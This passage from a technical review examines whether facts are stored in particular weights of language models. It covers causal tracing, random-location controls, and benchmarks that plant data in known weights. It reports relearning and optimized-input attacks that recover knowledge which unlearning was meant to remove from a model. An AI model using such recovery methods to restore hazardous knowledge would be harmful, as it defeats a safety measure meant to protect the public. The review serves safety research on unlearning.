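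Suppose the ignored pattern is 1 for the Colosseum and −1 for the Eiffel Tower, while a dormant pattern that favours "Rome" is 0 for both. Their activations are then $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. An experimenter now takes the Eiffel Tower run and copies in the Colosseum's value, but only along the diagonal direction $(1,1)$. The result is

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The dormant pattern has gone from 0 to 1, so the model may now answer "Rome", although this block did nothing to distinguish the landmarks before. A rank-one edit can work the same way by connecting a previously ignored pattern to an output that changes the answer.

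Makelov and colleagues found interventions of this kind that closely matched ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the ignored component, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. In GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task, they found similar directions even after replacing an MLP block's weights with random numbers. A block with random weights can't hold anything the model learned, so a successful intervention is poor evidence of storage. Edits had generalized best at layer 18, just below the layers where the close match with ROME begins. The match therefore mainly explains why edits also work away from layer 18, and doesn't show that the middle layers store nothing.

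### Locating the lookup instead of the output

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) defend localization but not causal tracing. They confirm that restricting changes to parts chosen by tracing often works no better than updating the whole model. They attribute this to choosing parts by their effect on the final answer, which favours the late parts that extract a fact and put it into words, and misses the earlier MLP blocks that look it up.

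They tested this on 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports. To find the lookup, they trained probes to predict the sport from activations at each layer and selected the MLP blocks where accuracy rose rapidly. Facts from CounterFact have too many different answers for such probes, so they identified the parts that write the answer directly and selected the MLP blocks with the largest effect through those parts. They then fine-tuned only the selected parts to make the model give false answers, with the same number of trainable weights for lookup, tracing and random selection. The models were Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

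When the researchers changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, the lookup edits carried over much better to multiple-choice questions, where the models picked the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than after edits at other locations. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the original knowledge after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after lookup edits. Probes could still decode the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly after the tracing-guided edits.

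This does not contradict Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured whether the new answer appeared. The choice of location made a large difference to whether the old answer could return, which matters more for hazardous knowledge.

The evidence is narrow. The relearning test was informative only for these athletes. On the CounterFact facts, relearning failed regardless of where the edits had been made. For a whole sport, relearning was too easy because a model could infer the answer for the remaining athletes from the examples. With only three sports, a model can also guess correctly fairly often, so the 63% and 20% are more useful for comparison with each other than as measures of surviving knowledge. The probe results may also favour lookup edits, because probes had helped choose the layers.

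### Newer models and editors

More recent work supports the finding that the choice of layer matters more than the individual fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. In GPT-2 XL, the best single layer reached 98.7% rewrite accuracy on CounterFact, against 100% for the best layer per fact. On a set of biographies, the best single layer reached 82.6% and the best layer per fact 89.0%, while the layer chosen by causal tracing reached only 68.9%.

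The best layers to edit varied much more between models than between datasets. Datta and colleagues predicted them well by measuring how closely each layer's weight changes for the old answer aligned with those for the new one. Layers chosen this way usually beat those chosen by tracing, which beat random layers. But because the measure also uses the new answer, it indicates where an edit is likely to work and doesn't directly show where the old fact is stored.

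In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. The rank correlation between how tracing and editing ordered the layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in later layers after the tracing effects had faded. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream is not specific to tracing. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them out.

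The 0.98 figure compares layers using averages over many facts, so it is compatible with the near-zero correlations in GPT-J. Tracing effects and edits can both be strong on average in the same region of a model, even when tracing a particular fact does not help in editing that fact.

The advantage of tracing over a simple default can also be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers, using a version of Gemma 3 that handles images and text. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time in the traced layers and 94.8% in the last three. Tracing did better on one measure of generalization, 75.0% to 70.9%, but worse on one measure of whether other answers stayed the same.

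Even so, *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes locate-then-edit as a mainstream approach and causal tracing as a common way to locate facts. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, uses tracing to choose six neighbouring layers to edit. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the trace peaked at layer 4, and the method edits layers 2 to 7. Its developers say that these weights do not store facts in isolation. Using tracing this way can be sensible, since an editing method may only need a region that suits the average fact, but it does not establish that any particular fact is stored there.

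Tracing may be even harder to apply to knowledge more complex than a single fact. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces general rules in three models of seven or eight billion parameters, presenting each rule as a formula, a description and a worked instance. The traced effects peaked in earlier layers for formulas and descriptions, and in middle layers for instances. If the same holds for hazardous procedures, tracing a model's description of a procedure could point to different layers than tracing its answer about a specific case.

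## Whether edits at other locations work as well

A successful edit to one part of a model is weak evidence that the part stores anything until someone has compared it with edits elsewhere. Researchers can make this comparison with a matched random control, but it is fair only if they tune the edits to the random parts just as carefully.

Let $S(P,e)$ be the success of an edit $e$ confined to part $P$. The advantage of $P$ over random parts $P'$ is

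$$\Delta = \max_e S(P,e) - \mathbb{E}_{P'}\big[\max_e S(P',e)\big].$$

Suppose a simple editing recipe scores 0.8 in the chosen part and 0.3 in random ones, but the best possible edit scores 0.9 in both. Then $\Delta$ is zero. The recipe happens to suit the chosen part, which has no advantage as a place to edit.

### Steering a model toward truthful answers

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a real case of this kind. They repeated a published experiment on Alpaca-7B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions. The original method, inference-time intervention, has three steps:

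1. Train a linear probe on the output of each of the 1,024 heads to tell truthful answers from false ones.
2. Keep the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each of these heads, subtract its average output on false answers from its average on truthful ones, and add a multiple of the difference to its output whenever the model writes a token.

They scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness and multiplied the two scores, so that a model could not do well by refusing to answer. They then applied the same procedure to 16 random sets of 16 heads. The chosen heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

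The chosen heads appear to have passed a random control, but the same activations determined both which heads to use and what to add to them. In a head with an inaccurate probe, the difference between the two averages may be mostly noise, so adding it would do little even if a better edit to that head could work.

Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each set of heads. They trained on pairs of truthful and false answers, raising the probability of the truthful one relative to the other. If $x$ is the residual stream after an attention block, the edit changes it to

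$$x' = x + (a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in H} W_h b_h .$$

Here $o$ is the combined output of all the heads in the layer, $W_h$ is the matrix that writes head $h$'s output into the stream, and $H$ is the set of heads under test. Training determines $b_h$, which controls what the edit adds through each head, and $a$, which controls how strongly the edit acts at each token. They also raised the learning rate for smaller sets of heads, which worked better with larger training steps.

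Optimized edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as the same training applied to all 1,024 heads, which Wang and Veitch treat as full fine-tuning. But optimized edits at the random heads often worked just as well, even though the simple recipe had done very badly at those same heads.

Editing sixteen heads might give the training too much freedom, so the researchers also drew 24 single heads at random and optimized an edit at each. The edits at five of these heads matched full fine-tuning, and probes were not accurate at any of the five.

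However, even a single-head edit can use information from the other heads in its layer. The edit writes through only one head because $b_h$ is restricted to $H$, but $a$ is not restricted and draws on the outputs of all 32 heads.

### What follows from a tie with random parts

The argument is easiest to see as a ratio. The success of an edit supports a claim of storage only to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1:

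$$\frac{P(\text{edit succeeds} \mid \text{the part stores the target})}{P(\text{edit succeeds} \mid \text{it does not})}.$$

If random sets of 16 heads nearly always allow a successful edit, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and success is almost no evidence that the edited heads store the target. For single heads, the denominator of the ratio, which is the success rate at random heads, is about 5/24. Even if an edit always succeeded at a head that stored the target, the ratio would be only about 5, which is little help in singling out one head among 1,024.

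If edits at other locations work equally well, the original edit is poor evidence that the knowledge is stored where it was made, but the storage claim could still be true. Wang and Veitch draw the stronger conclusion that truthfulness "does not appear to be localizable", because they see no useful sense in which a behaviour is located at a place where edits work no better than at a random one. That is reasonable if the aim is to control the behaviour. But a part of the model could hold knowledge that training elsewhere can override, as in the "Sydney" example.

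Truthfulness is also very different from a stored fact, because it is a way of answering hundreds of unrelated questions. A model might score higher by becoming more sceptical in general, without changing what it has stored about any of them. Wang and Veitch did find that the probe-selected heads kept a slight advantage when they measured the probabilities of fixed answers instead of what the model wrote. They suggest that those heads may be special for what the model "knows" but not for what it says, though they don't consider this rigorous evidence of location.

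Intervening on chosen parts of a model can have far more effect than intervening on random ones when no training is involved. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tests neurons selected for a particular language by shifting their activations to the average for other languages. The control shifts the same number of random neurons in each layer by the same distance relative to their normal variation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the control did about 1% as much damage to the target language, and it hurt other languages just as much.

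The control rules out the possibility that any shift of that size would do the damage. Like ablation, the experiment tests what the neurons contribute to the model's normal operation. Wang and Veitch instead tested what heads can be trained to do. A randomly chosen part of the model may contribute nothing to a behaviour now and still be a good place to add that behaviour through training.

### Unlearning with attributed and random weights

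Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran the same kind of comparison for removing knowledge. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and made 10% of it the forget set. They compared value vectors, their name for the output weights of single MLP neurons.

Three existing methods ranked the vectors by relevance to the forget set. Activations scores vectors by how strongly each neuron contributes to the output. MemFlex selects vectors where the training signal for forgetting is strong and differs enough in direction from the signal for retaining. WAGLE estimates how much each vector contributes to forgetting and subtracts a penalty for harm to other knowledge. Lee and colleagues ran unlearning with updates to only the top 10% of vectors, then repeated it with a random 10%.

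More training usually causes both more forgetting and more damage, so they did not judge each method at a single stopping point. They mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5% and measured forgetting and retention at each step. The trade-off score is the area under the resulting curve. A second score measures how closely the model resembles one that never saw the forgotten authors, at the point where its general usefulness has fallen to 95% of the original. Higher is better for both scores, which for the second means closer to zero.

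| Vectors updated | Trade-off, Llama 3.1 8B | Trade-off, OLMo 2 7B | Resemblance, Llama 3.1 8B | Resemblance, OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 | −14.87 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 | −16.84 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 | −15.97 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 | −16.61 | −15.17 |

The random vectors did best in every column. Lee and colleagues had adapted WAGLE, so they also tested its original form, which ranks individual weights and updates the top 80%. Random weights still did slightly better on the trade-off (0.536 to 0.532) and clearly better on resemblance (−11.40 to −13.54). When the researchers updated only 5% of the vectors, or used a different unlearning method, WAGLE did marginally better than random selection on the trade-off but still worse on resemblance.

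Equal tuning matters here too, because the random vectors needed a learning rate six times higher than those chosen by Activations or WAGLE to make the model forget almost completely. With one rate for all, the attribution methods would probably have seemed much more effective. They evidently find weights that strongly influence the answers, but updating those weights gives no better balance between forgetting and retention than updating random ones.

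### When the location is known in advance

Attribution may simply have picked the wrong weights. To exclude this, Lee and colleagues decided where the knowledge would go:

1. They trained a model on the retain set only, updating all its weights.
2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set, so that everything the model learned about the forgotten authors had to go there.
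3. They unlearned the forget set by updating either those same vectors or a different random 10%.

The experiment compared unlearning in the region where the knowledge was planted with unlearning in another region, using two models and four unlearning methods, with five runs of each combination. One method directly lowers the probability of the old answers, two train the model to disprefer them, and the last pushes the model's activations toward a random direction. In all eight combinations, the average trade-off scores for the two regions were within 0.007 of each other. The planted region did better in four combinations and worse in four, and no difference was statistically significant (all p > 0.3). On invented personal records, the planted region scored 0.482 and the other region 0.473.

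All four methods train on the model's outputs or activations without specifying what the weights should become, so they might not make full use of knowing the location. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the output of every MLP block to match that of the model from step 1, which had never seen the forget set. Updating the wrong region produced about as close a match as updating the right one.

They conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on a fixed set of weights. This holds for the scores they used, but it doesn't cover what remains in the model. When they updated the wrong region, the planted vectors stayed exactly as training had left them. Anyone could replace the updated region with its values from the step 1 model and recover the original model, including its answers about the forgotten authors. Those answers must come from the planted vectors, because the step 1 model has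 never seen those authors.

The regions were also large. In Llama 3.1 8B, 10% of the value vectors is about 46,000 vectors, or 188 million weights, while the forget set had 400 answers. Almost any region of that size may be able to counteract the planted one, and the result might not hold for a region a hundred times smaller. Lee and colleagues note that ordinary training updates all the weights, so their findings may not apply to knowledge that a model acquired that way.

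### How strong the case for lookup layers is

Guo and colleagues tested relearning, which Lee and colleagues did not. Edits to the MLP blocks that look up a fact resisted relearning much better than edits guided by causal tracing. In Gemma 7B, the lookup blocks for sports facts were those in layers 2 to 7 of 28. Guo and colleagues' comparisons also included edits to random parts of the model, random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks and the whole model.

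In one task, models were trained to stop naming the sport of any basketball player in the set. They were then tested on the same players with multiple-choice questions that listed four sports. Lower scores mean better unlearning.

| Parts updated | Accuracy in the original wording | Accuracy in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP blocks | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% |
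| Attribution patching (a fast approximation of causal tracing) | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% |

The lookup edit and the attribution patching edit both removed the answer completely in the original wording, but only the lookup edit carried over to the new format. The random row is not a fair control because the unlearning had barely begun. The model still gave the old answer 95.2% of the time in the wording it was trained on.

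Poor tuning may be the reason. Guo and colleagues report that the best learning rate depends heavily on which parts are updated, but they tuned it only for lookup, causal tracing and the whole model. The random parts used the causal tracing settings, and the random MLP blocks used the lookup settings.

Lookup edits resisted relearning best, but Guo and colleagues describe edits to random parts, random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks and the whole model as competitive. The gap between 63% and about 20% of knowledge recovered therefore shows mainly that the locations found by causal tracing were bad places to edit. An attack on Gemma 2 9B that optimized extra input to bring back the old answers is consistent with this. It recovered over 60% after output-based edits but less than 40% after edits to the lookup blocks, all MLP blocks or the whole model.

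The better evidence for editing the lookup layers comes from tests in a different format. Edits to these layers beat every alternative on the multiple-choice questions, by a larger margin on CounterFact than on the sports facts. They also did best on reworded CounterFact prompts, except when the researchers edited the facts in successive batches, where edits to random parts did better. So the lookup layers seem to be a good place to change a fact, but the random controls are too poorly tuned to show how much better these layers are than an ordinary set of MLP blocks.

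### Controls in two recent unlearning methods

Methods tested on hazardous knowledge still often lack this control. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds one circuit that supports answers to the forget set and another that supports answers to the retain set. It translates both into logical conditions and uses a solver to decide which neurons to change. If dangerous answers need either neuron A or neuron B, and retained skills need both B and C, then A must change, C must stay the same, and B is a conflict. CLUE trains neurons like A only to forget, and neurons like B both to forget and to retain.

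On Zephyr-7B, with pronoun puzzles as the retain set, CLUE lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.5% to 38.3% and average accuracy on unrelated tasks from 62.4% to 49.9%. Training the whole model with the same forgetting objective lowered them to 39.5% and 38.5%, respectively. CLUE's advantage was therefore almost entirely in preserving accuracy on unrelated tasks.

The main experiments compare CLUE with four other localization methods and three ways of training the whole model, but not with randomly chosen neurons. CLUE changed about 56% of the weights in this test, while the other methods changed between 74% and 100%, so part of its advantage might come from changing fewer weights. Comparing it with a random set of the same size would help check this, although the two sets would have to overlap because only 44% of the weights lie outside CLUE's selection.

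In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) chose a layer separately for each input. They started with a model trained only on TOFU's retain set and copied in residual-stream states, one at a time, from a model trained on the full dataset. Copying the last layer's state is almost guaranteed to produce the forgotten answer, so the useful measure is the earliest layer whose copied state is enough, which varied widely between inputs.

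TULIP estimates the relevant layer as the earliest one from which the right token consistently ranks first when the model's final output matrix is applied directly to the residual stream. It then trains the model to remove the direction for that token at that layer. TULIP measures success at that layer, but the training can change weights in every layer up to it. On WMDP's biology questions, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 37.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.9% to 52.8%.

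Kim and colleagues tested alternative locations. Using any one fixed layer for all inputs worked less well than using the layer they estimated for each input, and so did shifting each estimated layer earlier or later by a set amount. But they also say that their layer estimate and training objective are well matched, since both depend on the same output direction. The truthfulness experiment has the same difficulty, because one set of activations determined both the heads and the steering vector.

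Applying four older unlearning objectives at TULIP's layers improved forgetting in every case, though each result came from a single run. This partly answers whether edits at other locations work as well. The main experiments don't include the most direct control, which would shuffle the chosen layers among the inputs. Shuffling would keep the same mix of layers and break only the link between each input and the layer chosen for it.

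### An experiment that could reconcile the results

The findings are consistent if an edit's location matters little for changing an answer but more for whether the old knowledge survives. Edits to many parts of a model can override an answer, which would explain why different locations worked equally well in Wang and Veitch's and Lee and colleagues' experiments, neither of which tested relearning. *LACUNA* offers some support. In its tests on planted personal data, confining updates to the right weights barely improved output scores over the best rival method but left fewer email addresses recoverable. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise proposes using which weights an edit changes to predict how well it resists relearning, because the total size of the change can be misleading.

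This explanation can be tested on the planted authors. A researcher could make one model unlearn them by editing the planted region and another by editing the other region, to the same degree, then retrain both models on half of the forgotten authors and test them on the rest. If the explanation is right, the model with its planted vectors intact should recover more. Equal recovery would count against the explanation, or suggest that learning about some authors does little to reactivate what the model holds about the others.

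For knowledge acquired in ordinary training, the comparison would need to include lookup blocks, blocks chosen by tracing, and random MLP blocks of the same size, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. Before any retraining, all the edited models should show equal forgetting when tested with the original wording and perform equally well on general tasks. Repeating the comparison with smaller and smaller parts would show whether random blocks work as well as the others only because they are large.

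## Tests on knowledge planted in known weights

Checking whether a localization method has found the right weights is hard because, for most of what a model knows, the only thing to compare the result against is another localization method. Suppose one method picks 100 neurons for the fact about Canberra and a second picks 90 of the same ones. They could agree because both favour neurons with a strong effect on the output, and those neurons may only route information. *LACUNA* objects that any benchmark that takes its correct answers from an attribution method is circular, since it measures agreement with that method and has no independent reference to show whether either method is right. Successful edits can't supply that reference, because edits also succeed at weights that don't store the knowledge.

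Planting knowledge in known weights avoids circular reasoning, because researchers know where the knowledge is before they run any localization method. They choose some weights, freeze the rest and train the model on something new. Lee and colleagues planted facts about authors, then compared unlearning in the weights that held those facts with unlearning in other weights. The same approach can test whether a localization method finds the right weights.

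### Sentences planted in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. Their models had learned only from older text. For each sentence, they started from a fresh copy of the model and followed these steps:

1. Choose 1% or 0.1% of the MLP neurons at random, across all layers.
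2. Train only the output weights of those neurons until the model predicts the sentence almost perfectly.
3. Have a localization method pick a fixed share of the neurons in every layer.
4. Compute recall, the share of the planted neurons that the method picked.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 MLP neurons, the smaller setting puts one sentence into about 307 neurons with 491,000 output weights.

They tested five methods. "Activations" scores neurons by how strongly they contribute to the output, and integrated gradients is the technique behind knowledge neurons. "Zero-out" switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts the sentence. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks. They keep the weights fixed and learn a mask $m$, with one number per neuron, that solves

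$$\min_m \; \big[\text{error on the sentence with mask } m\big] + \lambda\,\big[\text{size of } m\big].$$

The first term favours keeping the neurons that the model needs to recite the sentence, and the second favours switching off the rest. Hard Concrete also pushes each number toward 0 or 1, because at test time a neuron is either on or off.

The table gives recall when each method picks as many neurons as the researchers planted, so recall is also the share of the method's picks that are correct. Pythia is a family of open models with public training text.

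| Method | GPT-2 XL, 0.1% planted | GPT-2 XL, 1% planted | Pythia 6.9B, 0.1% planted | Pythia 6.9B, 1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5% | 29.7% | 46.4% | 36.8% |
| Slimming | 35.4% | 19.3% | 48.5% | 39.9% |
| Zero-out | 14.3% | 4.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8% | 4.3% | 29.3% | 12.8% |
| Activations | 7.5% | 2.1% | 34.0% | 7.9% |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

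Every method beat random choice, often by a wide margin, but a method can beat chance and still be wrong about most of the neurons it selects. When knowledge was planted in 0.1% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, integrated gradients found about 42 of the 307, more than a hundred times as many as chance would give, but the other 265 or so it selected were wrong. Hard Concrete found about 146. When it selected five times as many neurons, its recall rose to 68%, but about 1,300 of the 1,500 selected were wrong.

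Chang and colleagues think the two mask methods did best because they assess many neurons together. Zero-out tests each neuron alone, so a neuron with a backup can seem unimportant.

The chosen neurons are also an imperfect ground truth, because training may leave some of them with no real role in reproducing the sentence. A method that correctly ignored those neurons would score lower. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They expected it to be smaller when they planted the sentence in fewer neurons, since the model would then need a larger share of them, and the methods' recall was higher when they used 0.1% of neurons than when they used 1%.

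### Passages that the models had memorized in ordinary training

The second benchmark uses text that the models had already memorized, such as poems, software licences and mailing addresses. It contains 505 passages for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage, the model could recite the next 48 almost word for word.

Nobody knows where these passages are stored, so the researchers switched off the neurons that a method had picked for one passage and measured the effect on that passage and on all the others. They preferred this to retraining the neurons because retraining can produce the desired change even in neurons that don't store the passage.

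In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete picked lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target passage and 14.7 on the other passages. Switching off the same share picked by integrated gradients lowered it by 32.3 and 4.9 points, and random neurons by 0.2 points in both cases. Integrated gradients affected the other passages less, but it also erased less of the target. When Hard Concrete picked 0.1% of the neurons, accuracy fell by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on the others, about the same as for integrated gradients with five times as many neurons.

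The other passages damaged tended to be related to the target. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one mailing address also damaged other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues found web pages that quote several of these works together, which might have led the model to store them together. They leave open whether the methods are imprecise or the model really uses the same neurons for related text. Tests on the planted sentences show that even the best method is often wrong, which makes imprecision a credible explanation but doesn't rule out sharing. If the model shares neurons, no method could find a set that serves only one passage. A recipe for a nerve agent might likewise share neurons with text about pesticides.

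The passages also seem to be spread over many layers. Switching off neurons in a single layer usually erased much less than switching off the same number across 47 layers. The exception was the first layer tested, where switching off neurons damaged all the passages.

The two benchmarks ranked the five methods in the same order, which is some of the best evidence that tests on planted text predict how methods perform on naturally stored text. This evidence covers only word-for-word recitation, though, which Chang and colleagues distinguish from knowing a fact that people can express in many ways.

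### Personal data planted in scattered weights

Chang and colleagues planted one sentence at a time and didn't test unlearning. *LACUNA* extends the approach to both, using the personal details of invented people:

1. Take 1,200 invented profiles, written up as articles, forum posts, reviews and so on, and divide them into six groups.
2. Assign each group its own random 5% of the weights in the attention and MLP blocks, leaving out the last two layers. No weight belongs to two groups.
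3. Continue training two open models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, on a mixture of the profiles, questions and answers about them, and ordinary text. Text about a group's people changes only that group's weights, while ordinary text can change any weight.
4. Train small add-on matrices in the last two layers so that the model answers questions, using 150 profiles set aside for this purpose.
5. Keep the people whose details the model can now recite. Use three groups for forgetting and three for retention, with 100 profiles on each side for each type of data.

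The four types of data are email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. Gradient masking, the technique in step 3, can also confine hazardous knowledge to weights that a developer can later remove.

The developers chose 5% because neither model memorized the profiles well enough with 1% or 2%. Even with 5%, the models memorized fewer details than when every weight could change. Their general ability stayed close to that of the original models.

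### A score for which weights a method changed

To measure precision, the developers compare the weights before and after unlearning and give each weight a score $s$, such as the size of its change. They then compute the ROC AUC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{planted}} > s_{\text{other}}) + \tfrac12 P(s_{\text{planted}} = s_{\text{other}}).$$

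The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight scores higher than a randomly chosen other weight, with ties counting half. Suppose unlearning changes two planted weights by 0.9 and 0.4, and three other weights by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The planted weight changes more in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If all five weights changed equally, the AUC would be 0.5, which is chance level.

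The size of the change is one type of score. Another measures how far unlearning reverses the planting. If planting raised a weight from 0.10 to 0.13 and unlearning lowered it to 0.11, unlearning reversed two thirds of the increase. A third type compares the change from unlearning with the change the same method makes to a model that never received the planted data in those weights, and a fourth combines all of these. The developers report whichever score gives a method its highest AUC.

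### Precision and leakage

They tested three existing unlearning methods. SimNPO trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely, and pushes less as they become unlikely. It had ranked first of eight methods in *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which warns that its ranking procedure has limitations. AlphaEdit, from the same family as ROME and MEMIT, edits the MLP output matrices in layers 4 to 8 and removes the part of each change that would affect the knowledge it is meant to preserve. MemFlex updates whole modules where the training signals for forgetting and retaining differ.

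The comparison also includes an oracle, OracleGrad, which is given the weights where the forget set was planted and changes only those. It uses a simple objective, Gradient Difference, which makes the model worse at predicting the forget set and better at predicting the retain set. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1B model.

| Method | Tokens still right in forgotten addresses | Tokens right in retained data | AUC |
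|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.915 |

The AUC hardly varied with model size or type of data. SimNPO stayed between 0.512 and 0.516 and the oracle between 0.910 and 0.915. The oracle probably falls short of 1 because it leaves some planted weights unchanged, which tie with all the others at zero. If it changes a share $q$ of the planted weights, the AUC based on the size of the change is

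$$q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12(1+q).$$

A value of 0.915 corresponds to a $q$ of 0.83. The reported figure is the best of several scores, so the oracle changed at most about 83% of the planted weights.

To try to recover the forgotten data, the developers then retrained each unlearned model on personal data it had memorized about people in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They prompted each model 200 times per forgotten person and counted that person's data as leaked if the correct detail appeared at least once. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and the oracle leaked least.

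For phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the retraining as well as the oracle did. MemFlex, whose AUC was at chance, leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. That model consistently leaked much less than the 1B model, and the developers can't tell whether unlearning had removed more of the information or their attack was too weak at that size. SimNPO and the oracle leaked mostly the same profiles in the 7B model, so some people's details may be harder to remove, though this comparison rests on very few profiles.

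SimNPO was resistant, but it also damaged the 7B model's general abilities. It lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 percentage points, while the oracle lowered them by at most 1.5. A model damaged that much may fail to recall a phone number for reasons unrelated to the weights that held it.

### Whether changing the right weights made the difference

The developers conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. The email results are consistent with this, but the oracle differs from the other methods in both its training objective and the weights it changes. A direct test would apply Gradient Difference to an equally large set of other weights, with equal tuning, and run the same attack. Lee and colleagues compared right and wrong regions but didn't retrain the models, so neither study isolates the effect of location on leakage. The phone number results also show that a method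 can resist this attack with an AUC close to chance.

Another difficulty with email addresses is that they are the most predictable of the four types of data, and an invented person's address may well contain their name. Retraining on other people's addresses could teach the model the usual format, and 200 attempts give it many chances to guess. Running the same attack on a model that never saw the forgotten people would show how many addresses come from guessing. Without that baseline, the leakage rate may overstate how much knowledge survived. But guessing alone wouldn't obviously favour the oracle over SimNPO, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

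The attack may also miss knowledge that remains. It follows the recipe from step 4, which trains only the last two layers, so it can help the model use what the planted weights in earlier layers still hold, but it can't rebuild those weights. An attacker with full access could retrain every layer, so low leakage here is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

The test of specificity was also easy, because the forget and retain sets always contain different types of data, such as email addresses to forget and licence numbers to keep. A method that stopped the model from giving anyone's email address would pass. The developers separated the types because some methods unlearned poorly when both sets contained the same type. Removing hazardous knowledge would be closer to that harder case, since dangerous and harmless protocols may look much alike.

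### What a score near chance says about localization

SimNPO trains the whole model and isn't presented as a way to locate knowledge. Its AUC of 0.515 shows only that it can suppress answers without concentrating its changes on the planted weights.

AlphaEdit and MemFlex do target specific components, but scattered weights put them at a disadvantage. Each group's 5% is spread at random over the attention and MLP matrices, so every matrix holds roughly the same share of planted weights and none is a better target than the others. To score well above 0.5, a method would have to change the planted weights more than the other weights in the same matrix. A rank-one edit can hardly do this, because its changes follow whole rows and columns and the planted weights don't. The scores didn't improve when the developers measured precision only within the components each method edited.

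The experiment did not test causal tracing on these models either, because the developers took AlphaEdit's target layers from earlier work. They had also tried planting the data in whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorized it about equally well. That version would be a fairer test of methods that select whole components.

The AUC could also test a localization method without any unlearning, using each weight's attribution score in place of $s$. But when the planted weights are a small fraction of the total, a method can have a high AUC even if its top-ranked weights are all wrong. Suppose researchers plant knowledge in 1,000 of a million weights, and a method ranks all 1,000 above 99% of the others but below the remaining 1%. Its AUC is 0.99, yet almost 10,000 wrong weights come first, so a list of the top 1,000 would contain no planted weights. For a claim that names particular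 weights, recall at a fixed list size, as Chang and colleagues measured it, is therefore more informative, although the developers count it as an advantage that the AUC doesn't depend on how many weights are planted.

### Whether planted knowledge resembles ordinary knowledge

In ordinary training, a fact can change any weight, and training may build on whatever the model already has for similar facts. Planting instead forces the fact into randomly selected weights. If a model normally looks up facts in a few middle MLP blocks, it can't use those blocks in the usual way when most of their weights are frozen while it learns the planted fact. *LACUNA* cautions that a model of this kind, which uses all its weights for every token, may not store memories in a very localized way.

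The planted data also came late in training and in large quantity. The 1B model had already trained on about four trillion tokens before the profiles and the questions about them added 3.4 billion more, or nearly three million for each invented person. By contrast, the details of a dangerous protocol might appear only a few times in a model's training data.

A phone number is also far more isolated than most hazardous knowledge. Nothing else the model knows depends on it, so deleting it should do little harm if the method finds the right weights. Knowing how to modify a virus depends on general biology that the model also uses for harmless questions. The oracle's small losses on general tests therefore don't show that removing such knowledge would do as little harm, even if we knew exactly which weights held it.

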